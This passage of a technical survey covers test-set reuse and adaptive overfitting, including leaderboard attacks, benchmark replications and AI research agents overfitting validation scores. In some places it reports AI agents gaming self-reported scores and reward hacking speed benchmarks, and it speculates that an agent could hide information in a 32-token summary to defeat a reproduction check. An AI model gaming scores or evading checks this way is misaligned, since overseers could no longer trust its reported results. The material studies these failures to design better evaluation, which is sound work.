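A pass budget suits a verifier that only needs to approve one design, but it is less suitable for a product that needs regular updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The US Food and Drug Administration, where several of them worked, was interested in letting manufacturers update machine-learning devices after approval, but new test data from patients is expensive.

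Feng and colleagues' check also returns one bit, "approved" or "not approved". The developer's possible proposals form a tree that branches after every answer, so a series of fifteen updates has 2<sup>15</sup> − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them, which makes each test very strict. Feng and colleagues instead let the developer assign more of the permitted error to the branches that are likely to occur. When an update is approved, its share passes to the tests that follow. They also treat each run of rejections after an approval as a fixed sequence, for the same reason that a searcher's proposals before the first pass form a fixed list. The method also accounts for the tendency of similar updates to succeed or fail together.

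In one simulation, the developer tried to overfit a test set of 100 records with 50 updates. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was unacceptable. A naive check that tested each update separately at the 10 percent level approved at least one in 75 percent of runs. The simulation measured how well a model ranks cases by the area under the curve, and on average the naive check reported an improvement of at least 0.02 when the true value had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected checks kept the false approval rate to the intended 10 percent.

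The corrections differed more in how many good updates they let through. With 800 test records and fifteen chances to submit an honest improvement, the developer got an average of two approvals with the Bonferroni correction and five with the fixed-sequence method. A third method, which also required the developer to file a plan of expected updates beforehand, allowed 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, tested on 500 real admissions. These are still few approvals, but a manufacturer may need only a few each year.

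### The margin that noise requires

A noisy check can pass a bad proposal through bad luck alone, even if the searcher has learned nothing. Suppose the verifier adds Laplace noise of width *b* to each failure rate before comparing it with the pass mark. The chance that the noise lowers a failure rate by more than *t* is half of e<sup>−t/b</sup>. To keep this chance down to α, the verifier has to set the pass mark below the limit by

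*t* = *b* ln(1/(2α))

With *b* = 0.01 and α = 10<sup>−6</sup>, the margin is 0.01 × ln(500,000) = 0.131, or 13.1 percentage points, on top of any margin for sampling error. If the limit on failures is below 13 percent, the pass mark is negative, so even a perfect controller would pass only if the random noise were negative enough.

The searcher can also exploit the noise by submitting the same bad controller repeatedly. Without noise, it would get the same answer every time. With new noise for each submission, a thousand attempts raise a one-in-a-million chance of passing to about one in a thousand. Keeping the total at one in a million would require α = 10<sup>−9</sup> and a margin of 20 points. The verifier could store its answers and repeat them, but the searcher could get around this by making a trivial change to the controller each time.

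Normal noise has thinner tails than Laplace noise, so with the same standard deviation it needs a margin of 6.7 points for α = 10<sup>−6</sup>, about half as much. A larger set of scenarios helps more, because the noise needed for a given privacy loss is inversely proportional to *n*. With AboveThreshold, a single pass and ε = 0.05, the engineer needs about 105,000 scenarios to reduce the margin for the Laplace noise on each query to one point.

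An exact check with a pass budget is therefore better for a verifier that gives only a few passes, since it needs no margin for noise. Noise becomes worthwhile when the verifier must give very many passes, because with noise the number of scenarios grows only with the square root of the budget, while with the exact check it grows in direct proportion.

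## Competition leaderboards and the record of test-set reuse

In machine-learning competitions, the rare event is a new best score. Companies such as Kaggle host contests in which teams predict hidden labels, and a public leaderboard ranks each team by its best submission so far. A team may submit hundreds of times, but the leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for submissions that fail to beat the team's previous best. Blum and Hardt used this observation to build the Ladder mechanism, which adds no noise and doesn't limit the number of submissions.

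### How the Ladder works

The organiser chooses a step η, such as one percentage point, and scores each team's submissions as follows:

```
best = minus infinity
for each submission:
    score = accuracy on the holdout labels
    if score > best + η:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
    report best
```

Suppose the step is one point and the leaderboard shows 61 percent. If the team's next submission scores 61.8 or 40, the leaderboard still shows 61, so the team can't tell the two results apart. If it scores 62.3, the leaderboard shows 62.

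The guarantee comes from counting transcripts. Each change raises the displayed score by at least η, so the score can change at most about 1/η times. As with a pass budget, the positions of these changes and the new scores determine everything the team saw. Recording them for *k* submissions takes roughly (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits, and a union bound over the possible transcripts limits the sampling error. Reducing η makes the displayed score more precise but allows more transcripts and therefore more overfitting. The errors from coarse scores and overfitting balance when η is about ((log *k*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, and the total error is then of the same order.

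With a million holdout records and a thousand submissions, the counting argument in Blum and Hardt's proof gives an upper limit of about 3.5 percentage points on the error, with 95 percent confidence. A million submissions would raise that limit only to 4.1 points. With 10,000 records and a thousand submissions, the limit is about 16 points.

The limit of about *n*² questions applies to mechanisms that answer every question accurately. The Ladder isn't subject to it because it guarantees only that the displayed score is close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Most submissions in a fingerprinting attack would leave that score unchanged, so the attacker would learn very little from them. An honest team also learns nothing from a submission that falls just short of changing the score.

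Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can reduce the error below the order of √((log *k*)/*n*), even if every submission is fixed in advance. For a million records, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower bound is 0.1 percentage points, while the Ladder's error bound is one point.

### Tests under attack and on real submissions

In their simulation with 4,000 scored coin-flip labels, Blum and Hardt strengthened the majority-vote attack to suit the Ladder. The attacker combined only the labelings that had set a new record, since it had learned nothing from the others. The displayed score still stayed within the range that chance would produce for the best of *k* random labelings. Records become rarer as the best score rises. Among a thousand random labelings, only seven or eight would set one even if the step were zero, and a majority vote among so few improves the score little.

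Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on real data from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The contest had 200 teams and 12,000 test records, 3,600 of which determined the public scores. Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 submissions through the Ladder and compared the resulting rankings with Kaggle's. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth teams swapped places. In the public ranking, the teams in fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order. These differences were not statistically significant.

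This contest had shown little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to the ranking when entrants compete honestly. The evidence that it protects against manipulation comes from the proof and the simulated attacks.

### Setting the step from the data, and adding noise

Because an organiser may not know in advance what step to use, Blum and Hardt also describe a parameter-free version, which they used in both tests. It compares each submission with the previous best, record by record, and computes the standard deviation *s* of the differences. The new submission must beat the previous best by more than *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. With 4,000 records, the required margin is about half a point if the two submissions differ in correctness on 10 percent of them, and about 0.16 points if they differ on 1 percent. The rule resembles a significance test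 at the 15 percent level, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it does not account for adaptivity or the number of tests.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a simple way to defeat the leaderboard. The attacker's first submission is half 0s and half 1s, and each later one swaps one 0 with one 1. If both changed labels become correct, accuracy rises by 2/*n*, which exceeds the required margin of √2/*n*, or about 1.4/*n*. The leaderboard then updates and confirms two labels. Changing one label at a time would fail because the gain and the margin would both be 1/*n*. If the leaderboard instead required a fixed step of one percentage point, a swap on 1,000 records would gain only 0.2 points and produce no update.

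The Ladder with a fixed step η also has a weakness, which Hardt (2017) exploits with a "shifted" majority attack in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Random labelings normally stop producing updates once the best score is high enough. But suppose the attacker already knows some of the labels because those records are easy. The attacker starts by getting them all wrong, then corrects some in each submission and guesses the remaining labels at random. Each submission beats the last, so the leaderboard keeps reporting scores. The attacker subtracts the part due to the easy records and learns how well each set of random guesses did. The attacker can get only about 1/η useful answers this way.

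Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, applies the sparse vector technique to the Ladder's comparisons and adds separate noise to each score it displays. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the error from about 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup> to about 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup>, or from 1 percentage point to 0.4 for a million records. Hardt proves that some noise is necessary for this improvement, because a mechanism whose displayed scores stay within 1/(2√*n*) of the sample scores can't beat the original Ladder's rate. Improving on 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup> would also improve the best known methods for answering general adaptive questions, so a quick advance seems unlikely.

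In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, or three percentage points for 10,000 records, removed most of the bias from the majority-vote attack. This is much less noise than the theorem requires. Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, had attacked the Ladder in a different way and proposed displaying a score computed from resampled records instead of the exact one. Hardt points out that this also amounts to adding noise, though without a better proven bound.

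### One team with many accounts

Blum and Hardt's simplest leaderboard gives each team its own Ladder, on the assumption that nobody enters under several names. Zheng extended the error bound to a participant with *M* accounts. The bound grows with the cube root of *M*, so eight accounts double it. If the participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard that rounds its scores, because each account's first score always appears.

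Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem. Zheng describes an attack with two accounts:

1. Submit a random guess from one account, and the same guess with one label changed from the other.
2. See which account ranks higher, and keep that version of the guess.
3. Change a label not yet tested and submit the result from the lower-ranked account.
4. If that account overtakes the other, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
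5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every label has been tested.

Each comparison reveals one correct label, so about *n* submissions are enough to reach a perfect score. The Ladder prevents this by rounding scores, which leaves accounts tied when their scores are nearly equal.

Organisers who can't enforce one account per team can use Blum and Hardt's other design, which runs one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. Giving every copy of an AI agent its own allowance of answers from a verifier would create the same problem as letting one team hold several accounts, because the copies can pool what they learn.

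### Public and private scores

Kaggle instead protects its final rankings by dividing the test records at random into a public and a private part. Teams submit predictions for all the records without knowing which part each record is in. The public leaderboard shows scores on the public part throughout the contest. Kaggle also calculates the private scores, but reveals them only at the end, when they decide the winner. It also limits how often teams can submit.

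Teams get no feedback from the private records, so each final entry is effectively a query fixed in advance, and the ordinary union bound applies. Teams can still overfit to the public leaderboard, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) points out that a team could lead it for a month and then finish last in the competition.

A contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, is a milder example. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. At one point this produced a sharp peak in performance on the public records but not on the private ones.

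### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Researchers have also reused benchmark test sets for years without any mechanism to protect them. By the late 2010s, two of the most heavily used were CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. ImageNet researchers had compared hundreds of published models on the same 50,000 images and had probably run thousands of unpublished trials on them too.

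In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the published progress was real by building new test sets as similar as possible to the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels with nearly the same instructions. They ran existing models on both the old and new test sets.

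| Model | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on new test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error in the new sets was only about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Overfitting could, and if so, more of the later models' apparent progress should have disappeared, because they came after more years of tuning on the original images.

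A one-point gain on the original test set corresponded to a larger gain on the new images, 1.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, but 2.1 points higher on a version made up of the images that most workers had chosen as good examples of their class.

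In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images by the proportion of workers who accepted them. With only about ten workers per image, some doubtful images scored well by luck, so the new set was harder than it appeared. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they measured.

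Neither result excludes every form of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Ruling this out would require new images from exactly the same distribution, such as some held back from the original collection.

### The record at Kaggle

Kaggle keeps part of a contest's test set private. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants may have overfitted the public part but got no feedback on the private part, so the gap between the two scores estimates the overfitting.

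In nearly all of the 34 contests examined most closely, which were scored by accuracy, private scores rose in step with public scores. The largest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public records. If those submissions had been random labelings of a two-class problem, a majority vote could have overfitted by about 12 points. The actual gap between public and private scores was close to zero. Another contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public records, and among the best tenth of submissions, private scores were about a point higher than public ones.

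The five contests with large gaps had other problems. In one, the organisers had not divided the records at random. Another had about 4,000 test records, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 records. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test records as a reasonable minimum.

Roelofs and colleagues found traces of milder overfitting. They calculated how often random division would produce gaps as large as those observed. In most of the four largest contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the best tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first attempts, which is consistent with overfitting. However, the calculation treated the submissions as independent, and with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. The gaps among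 top submissions were typically below one percentage point.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle limited submissions throughout.

Later work is mostly consistent with their findings. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle contests, found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public leaderboard, so it compares agents' scores against the private one. *MS MARCO* (2021) rechecked a leaderboard for search engines on 45 private queries, and the leading entry fell to an expected rank of third or fourth. Some fall is likely even without overfitting, because there were so few queries and the entry was picked for leading the public ranking.

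### Why people have overfitted so little

One explanation is that people submit similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. If the models had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62 percent. When a new model makes almost the same mistakes as an old one, its score is too high or too low by almost the same amount, so testing it adds little risk of overfitting to the test set.

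Under the usual bound, 257,397 models fixed in advance can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images before any score is likely to be wrong by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the measured similarity between models quadruples this number. Under a stronger assumption, that every model gets the easy images right and errs independently on the rest, the limit is about 100 million. Real models don't quite fit that assumption, but Mania and colleagues argue that the mistakes models share on hard images should raise the limit further.

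This protection depends on the habits of the people submitting. Recht and colleagues make the related point that researchers normally submit only models trained in standard ways on the same training data. A searcher trying to overfit can submit proposals with almost nothing in common, such as the random labelings in the majority-vote attack, which agree with one another on only half the records.

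Another explanation is the number of classes. With 1,000 possible labels, a random guess is rarely right, so its score reveals little about any label. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, even for a hostile analyst. Prior knowledge weakens this limit, because a good model can often narrow an image down to two likely classes. Their best attack on ImageNet used this and overfitted by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. On a two-class problem of the same size, the majority vote would gain about 10 points. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes. A safety check usually has two outcomes for each scenario, safe or unsafe, so it would not get the protection that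 many classes provide.

People also forget, or stop using, old results. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model the analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each answer, and derive better bounds for analysts who can't make arbitrary use of everything they have seen. Their model also covers gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, in various settings. The majority-vote attack needs every past answer because its last step weights them all equally. An analyst who could use only the last twenty scores on 10,000 records would gain about 1.4 points instead of ten. But a program can store every answer, and forgetting then offers no protection.

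Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may imitate the Ladder without intending to. If researchers respond to a test score only when it clearly beats the previous best, the other scores don't influence what they try next. Someone deliberately searching for a high score has no reason to ignore them, because low scores are as useful as high ones in the stronger majority-vote attack.

Recht and colleagues couldn't establish from their experiments which explanation matters most, and several probably contribute. Of the explanations described here, only the one based on the number of classes still limits a searcher that is trying to overfit. The mild record of test-set reuse in the 2010s is therefore good evidence about ordinary researchers, but much weaker evidence about a searcher that chooses its queries to expose a test set's errors.

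### Private trials at Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard can mislead even when nobody reuses a fixed test set. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. New questions arrive constantly, which should prevent the overfitting seen on a fixed set of labels.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had an advantage because they could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. They reported that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured rating would still exceed their true rating by about two standard errors on average. This would happen even if no version depended on earlier results.

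"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a separate automated benchmark with similar questions. The experiment didn't measure how much the model would have gained in live Arena votes.

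The Arena's operators disputed the criticism, replying that every company was welcome to submit more models and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others. They also objected to treating the versions as equally good, since a company that tests many and releases the best may really have a better model. A rating can reflect both luck and real improvement. New votes on the released version would separate the two, because only the part due to luck should fade.

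A reader of the leaderboard can't correct for private trials without knowing how many there were. For the same reason, a verifier's pass budget has to count every proposal the searcher tested, including those it never intended to use.

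## Automated search and overfitting to the validation set

Engineers often use software to tune models because it can test thousands of versions, while a person might test a few dozen. The software chooses *hyperparameters*, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate or the maximum depth of a decision tree. It picks a configuration (a value for each hyperparameter), trains a model with it, scores the model on the validation set and repeats. At the end it returns the configuration with the best score.

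Random search picks each configuration without regard to earlier scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration, so its queries are adaptive. Architecture search works the same way, but its settings include the design of a neural network, such as the number and width of its layers.

### Why the best score is too high

The winning score is biased upward even when no query is adaptive. Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of exactly 90 percent, and the validation set has 1,000 records. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The search reports the highest score, which is probably one that luck has raised. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average result is as follows:

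| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors above the truth | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 93.7% |

For large *k*, the expected maximum of *k* scores grows roughly as √(2 ln *k*), far more slowly than the √*k* growth of the majority-vote attack.

Real configurations tend to share mistakes, as the ImageNet models did, which reduces the bias. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 configurations would score 91.2 percent on average instead of 92.4.

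Real configurations also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary around 90 percent with a standard deviation of *s*, and the scores have a standard error of σ, then on average only a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. With *s* at two points, the highest-scoring of 100 independent configurations scores 95.6 percent and has a true accuracy of 94.5. With *s* at half a point, it scores 92.7 and has a true accuracy of 90.6, so most of its apparent gain is luck.

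Work on overfitting to the validation set usually starts from Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper on overfitting in model selection, although Andrew Ng had warned of the problem in 1997. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), Cawley and Talbot pointed out that a criterion such as a cross-validation score has variance as well as bias, because the data are finite. A search that optimises a high-variance criterion can therefore choose a model that does well on the validation data and poorly elsewhere. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments on synthetic data, validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse, but their evidence from real data was more limited.

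### Overtuning

An engineer can get an unbiased score by testing the winning configuration once on new records, but this doesn't recover a better one that the search has already discarded. Schneider and colleagues call that loss *overtuning*. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point.

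For example, suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20 percent, a later incumbent has 15 percent and the final one has 16 percent. The overtuning is one percentage point. To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide the overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration. Here that improvement is five points, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final incumbent had a test error of 21 percent, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the engineer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

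A validation score can be inflated without overtuning. If every score were two points too high, the search would still choose the right configuration.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches, covering many datasets and learning algorithms. They used only runs of random search or a fixed grid, and left out the 38.5 percent in which no incumbent improved the test score noticeably. About 60 percent of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. About 30 percent lost at least a tenth of the possible improvement, and about 10 percent ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. Some of the omitted runs may also have finished below their starting point, so the 10 percent figure isn't the share of all searches that did.

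Overtuning varied greatly between collections. FCNet had almost none, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15 percent ended worse than they began. One of those two, by Nagler and colleagues, varied the learning algorithm, the performance measure, the number of records and the validation method in every combination. Schneider and colleagues used its 14,400 runs of random search, each with 500 configurations, to estimate how each factor affects overtuning. The odds of overtuning roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations and then hardly changed. They were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

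The same collection, which also includes Bayesian optimisation runs, shows which remedies help. The percentages below are converted from the coefficients of the fitted statistical models.

| Change to the search | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 records instead of 500 | 47% lower | 34% smaller |
| Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout split | 38% lower | 39% smaller |
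| Bayesian optimisation (a program called HEBO) instead of random search | 9% higher | 26% smaller |
| A new random split for each configuration, all validation methods | 4% higher | 5% larger |
| A new random split for each configuration, one holdout split, scored by area under the curve | 23% lower | 24% smaller |

More data and repeated cross-validation help most, because they make the scores less noisy without hiding anything from the search. Stopping HEBO early reduced the size of the overtuning by about a quarter, but stopping too soon can miss better configurations. In Lévesque's earlier study of 118 datasets, reserving separate records for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because the search had fewer records to work with.

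When an optimiser adapts to earlier validation scores, it adds some overfitting beyond that from picking the best-scoring model. Schröder and colleagues separated these two biases in a study of 64 datasets, described by Schneider and colleagues. Larger validation sets reduced the bias from picking the best model, but the bias from adaptation could persist. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, but its chosen models did slightly better on the test data.

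Architecture search has the same problem, but the evidence from these collections is mixed. The FCNet searches chose the width and activation function of each layer as well as training settings, and they showed almost no overtuning. In two other collections, tuning neural networks led to more overtuning than tuning boosted decision trees. FCNet covers only small, simple networks on a few datasets, so this result may not extend to searches over large and varied designs.

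### AI research agents and unreliable scores

AI research agents are language models that write a training program, run it, read the results and decide what to change. They can search a much wider range of designs. Earlier studies found that an agent's test performance could fall as its search went on, and attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on 30 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench.

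In the earlier systems, each agent split the data, wrote its own evaluation code and reported its own scores. AIRA2 removes these tasks from the agents and gives them 80 percent of the labelled records for training. A separate program scores every solution on a fixed 10 percent, whose labels the agents never see, and returns only the score. The last 10 percent is kept out of the search and used only to choose the final solution.

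The table gives the average percentile that the agents would have reached on the contest leaderboards, with both versions running on eight graphics processors.

| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own solutions | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program scores them on fixed, hidden records | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hidden evaluation improved the agents' results by 15 percentile points after 24 hours and by nearly 20 after 72. (Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the gains as 13.0 and 18.4 in their text, which doesn't match their table.) With self-reported scores, the agents did not improve after the first day.

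Choosing the final solution by its score on the 10 percent of records that guided the agents' search gave results that kept improving as the search continued. Choosing by the unused 10 percent made little difference. If the agents had been overfitting the records that guided them, the results should have worsened as the search went on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that unreliable measurement had caused the earlier decline, partly through lucky data splits that favoured worse solutions. They expect that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

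Choosing the solution with the best test score would have added only about four percentile points. That figure overstates the gain, because the best of many noisy test scores is biased upward.

Some failures did not come from reusing a sample. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs in agents' evaluation code that gave perfect validation scores whatever data the agents used, and the search then built on a worthless solution. Agents can also game self-reported scores. Noise, rounding and query limits don't fix either fault, but an evaluation program outside the agent's control can prevent both. To tell a bug from overfitting, an engineer can run the same evaluation code on fresh records. An overfitted solution loses its advantage on them, but one that benefits from a bug keeps it.

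The hidden evaluation fixed the split, concealed the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing bugs, gaming or lucky splits.

Agents in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also had only modest gaps between validation and test results. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning problems in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent had three runs of 100 experiments on each problem, for a total of 324 runs. All the agents used the same language model and saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the version with the best validation result was tested once on held-out data.

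Zou and colleagues measured improvement as a fraction of the full range of possible scores, so a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent counts as 0.10. Across agents, the average test improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193, and the average gap between validation and test improvements ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. Autoresearch, an agent that keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, had the third-smallest gap. The gap had no statistically significant relation to final performance.

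These gaps are absolute differences, so a test result that is better than the validation result counts the same as one that is worse. Noise in the two measurements would make the average gap positive even without overfitting. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the average overfitting than to an estimate of it.

### Selecting the agent itself

A search can also select the agent that does the searching. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. Each rewritten agent worked on a set of tasks and saw only public scores. The researchers then graded its solutions on private data and kept the rewrite if its average grade was the best so far. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the best average grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

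The inner agent had no access to the private scores, so it could not optimise them directly. But the outer search did optimise them, which made the private data its validation set. The final grade of 0.778 was the highest of up to 100 noisy grades, so it is biased upward in the same way as the best score among 100 configurations.

The researchers therefore also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used. It matched or beat the agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four. Srikanth and colleagues say this is to be expected when the grade averages very different tasks, but overtuning could also explain it. They also warn that a single lucky grade could make a poor rewrite the starting point for all later ones.

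The researchers measured reward hacking separately, on tasks that asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors. An agent saw how fast each program ran in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the improvement remained when the program was part of a real training run. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the company's own agent. There were only 38 test cases, so the difference between the final agent and the company's is about three cases.

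The speed measurements were misleading because they timed programs in isolation, a flaw that taking more samples would not fix. Evaluation bugs can also lower scores. The private scoring script for one task counted every test case as a failure whenever a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this.

### Reproducing a result from a short summary

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful machine-learning strategies may be too simple to overfit much. A short description of a strategy has little room for details about particular validation records, which is the idea behind the description-length bound. AI agents make this idea easier to test, because researchers can start a new copy that remembers nothing of the earlier search.

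The experiment used eight datasets, with tasks that included classifying images, predicting incomes and training small language models. Copies of one language model, Claude Opus, filled all the roles:

1. An explorer changes a training program up to several hundred times and sees the validation score of each version.
2. Each time the explorer sets a new best score, a compressor reads its records and summarises the strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
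3. A reproducer receives only the summary and the training data, and trains its own model.
4. The researchers compare the two models' validation scores.

The explorers set 41 new best scores. In 38 cases, the reproducer came within 5 percent of the explorer's result or beat it. The other three cases were in image classification, where the summaries left out too much detail. With a blank summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the summaries contained useful information. The explorers' validation and holdout results also stayed close on all eight datasets.

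One of these searches gives further evidence about architecture. The explorer designed a language model with about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, including 12 layers of width 768. Reproducers matched it from a 16-token summary. An eight-token summary had no room for the batch size and two details of the layers, and performance fell sharply.

The formal guarantee for this test is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 records, the bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of nearly 20 percentage points. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat close agreement as evidence that the strategy was simple, but do not claim it certifies the explorer's score.

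The researchers also tried to make the explorers overfit by giving them the validation records and telling them to maximise the validation score no matter what. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The explorers then trained on the validation records, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result.

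Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer's validation score at each of those 38 checkpoints. They also failed at six of the other 64, which were false alarms. The 38 cases were easy to detect because the explorers' advantage came from records that the reproducers didn't have. Checkpoints from the same run also tend to be similar, so these 38 detections are weaker evidence than 38 independent ones would be.

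An agent trying to defeat the test might be able to hide information in the summary. A 128-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 2,100 bits. That is enough to record which of a thousand random labelings to reverse in the majority-vote attack, if the reproducer can generate the same labelings. No agent in the experiment tried this.

### One bit of feedback per experiment

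Bertran and colleagues also restricted the feedback the explorer received. Blum and Hardt's Ladder displays a rounded score when a submission sets a new record. In the one-bit version, the explorer learns only whether its latest model improved on the previous best. Across three runs of each kind per dataset, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full numerical scores on the holdout data for all eight datasets.

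For the formal guarantee, the researchers fixed two limits in advance, 50 queries and seven improvements. The count of possible histories works as it does for a pass budget, except that the first model always counts as an improvement. At most C(49, *j* − 1) different models could therefore be the *j*th improvement. For the seventh, that is about 14 million. Dividing a 5 percent chance of failure equally among the seven improvements, the union bound gives

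error ≤ √( ln(2 × C(49, *j* − 1) × 7/0.05) / (2*n*) )

With 5,000 validation records, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. The limit for 50 queries would be about 6 points if the number of improvements were unrestricted, and about 20 points if the explorer saw exact scores.

The limits were tighter in the experiments because Bertran and colleagues used an inequality that is sharper when accuracy is far from 50 percent. On the five classification datasets, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. When the intervals for two models didn't overlap, the researchers could certify that the later model was better on the whole distribution.

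These searches did almost as well with coarse feedback as with numerical scores. The explorers seem to have needed the scores mainly to tell whether a change had helped, and one bit is enough for that. However, the explorers with numerical scores didn't overfit either. Like the test of the original Ladder on Kaggle submissions, the comparison therefore shows only that the restriction does little harm. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the proof.

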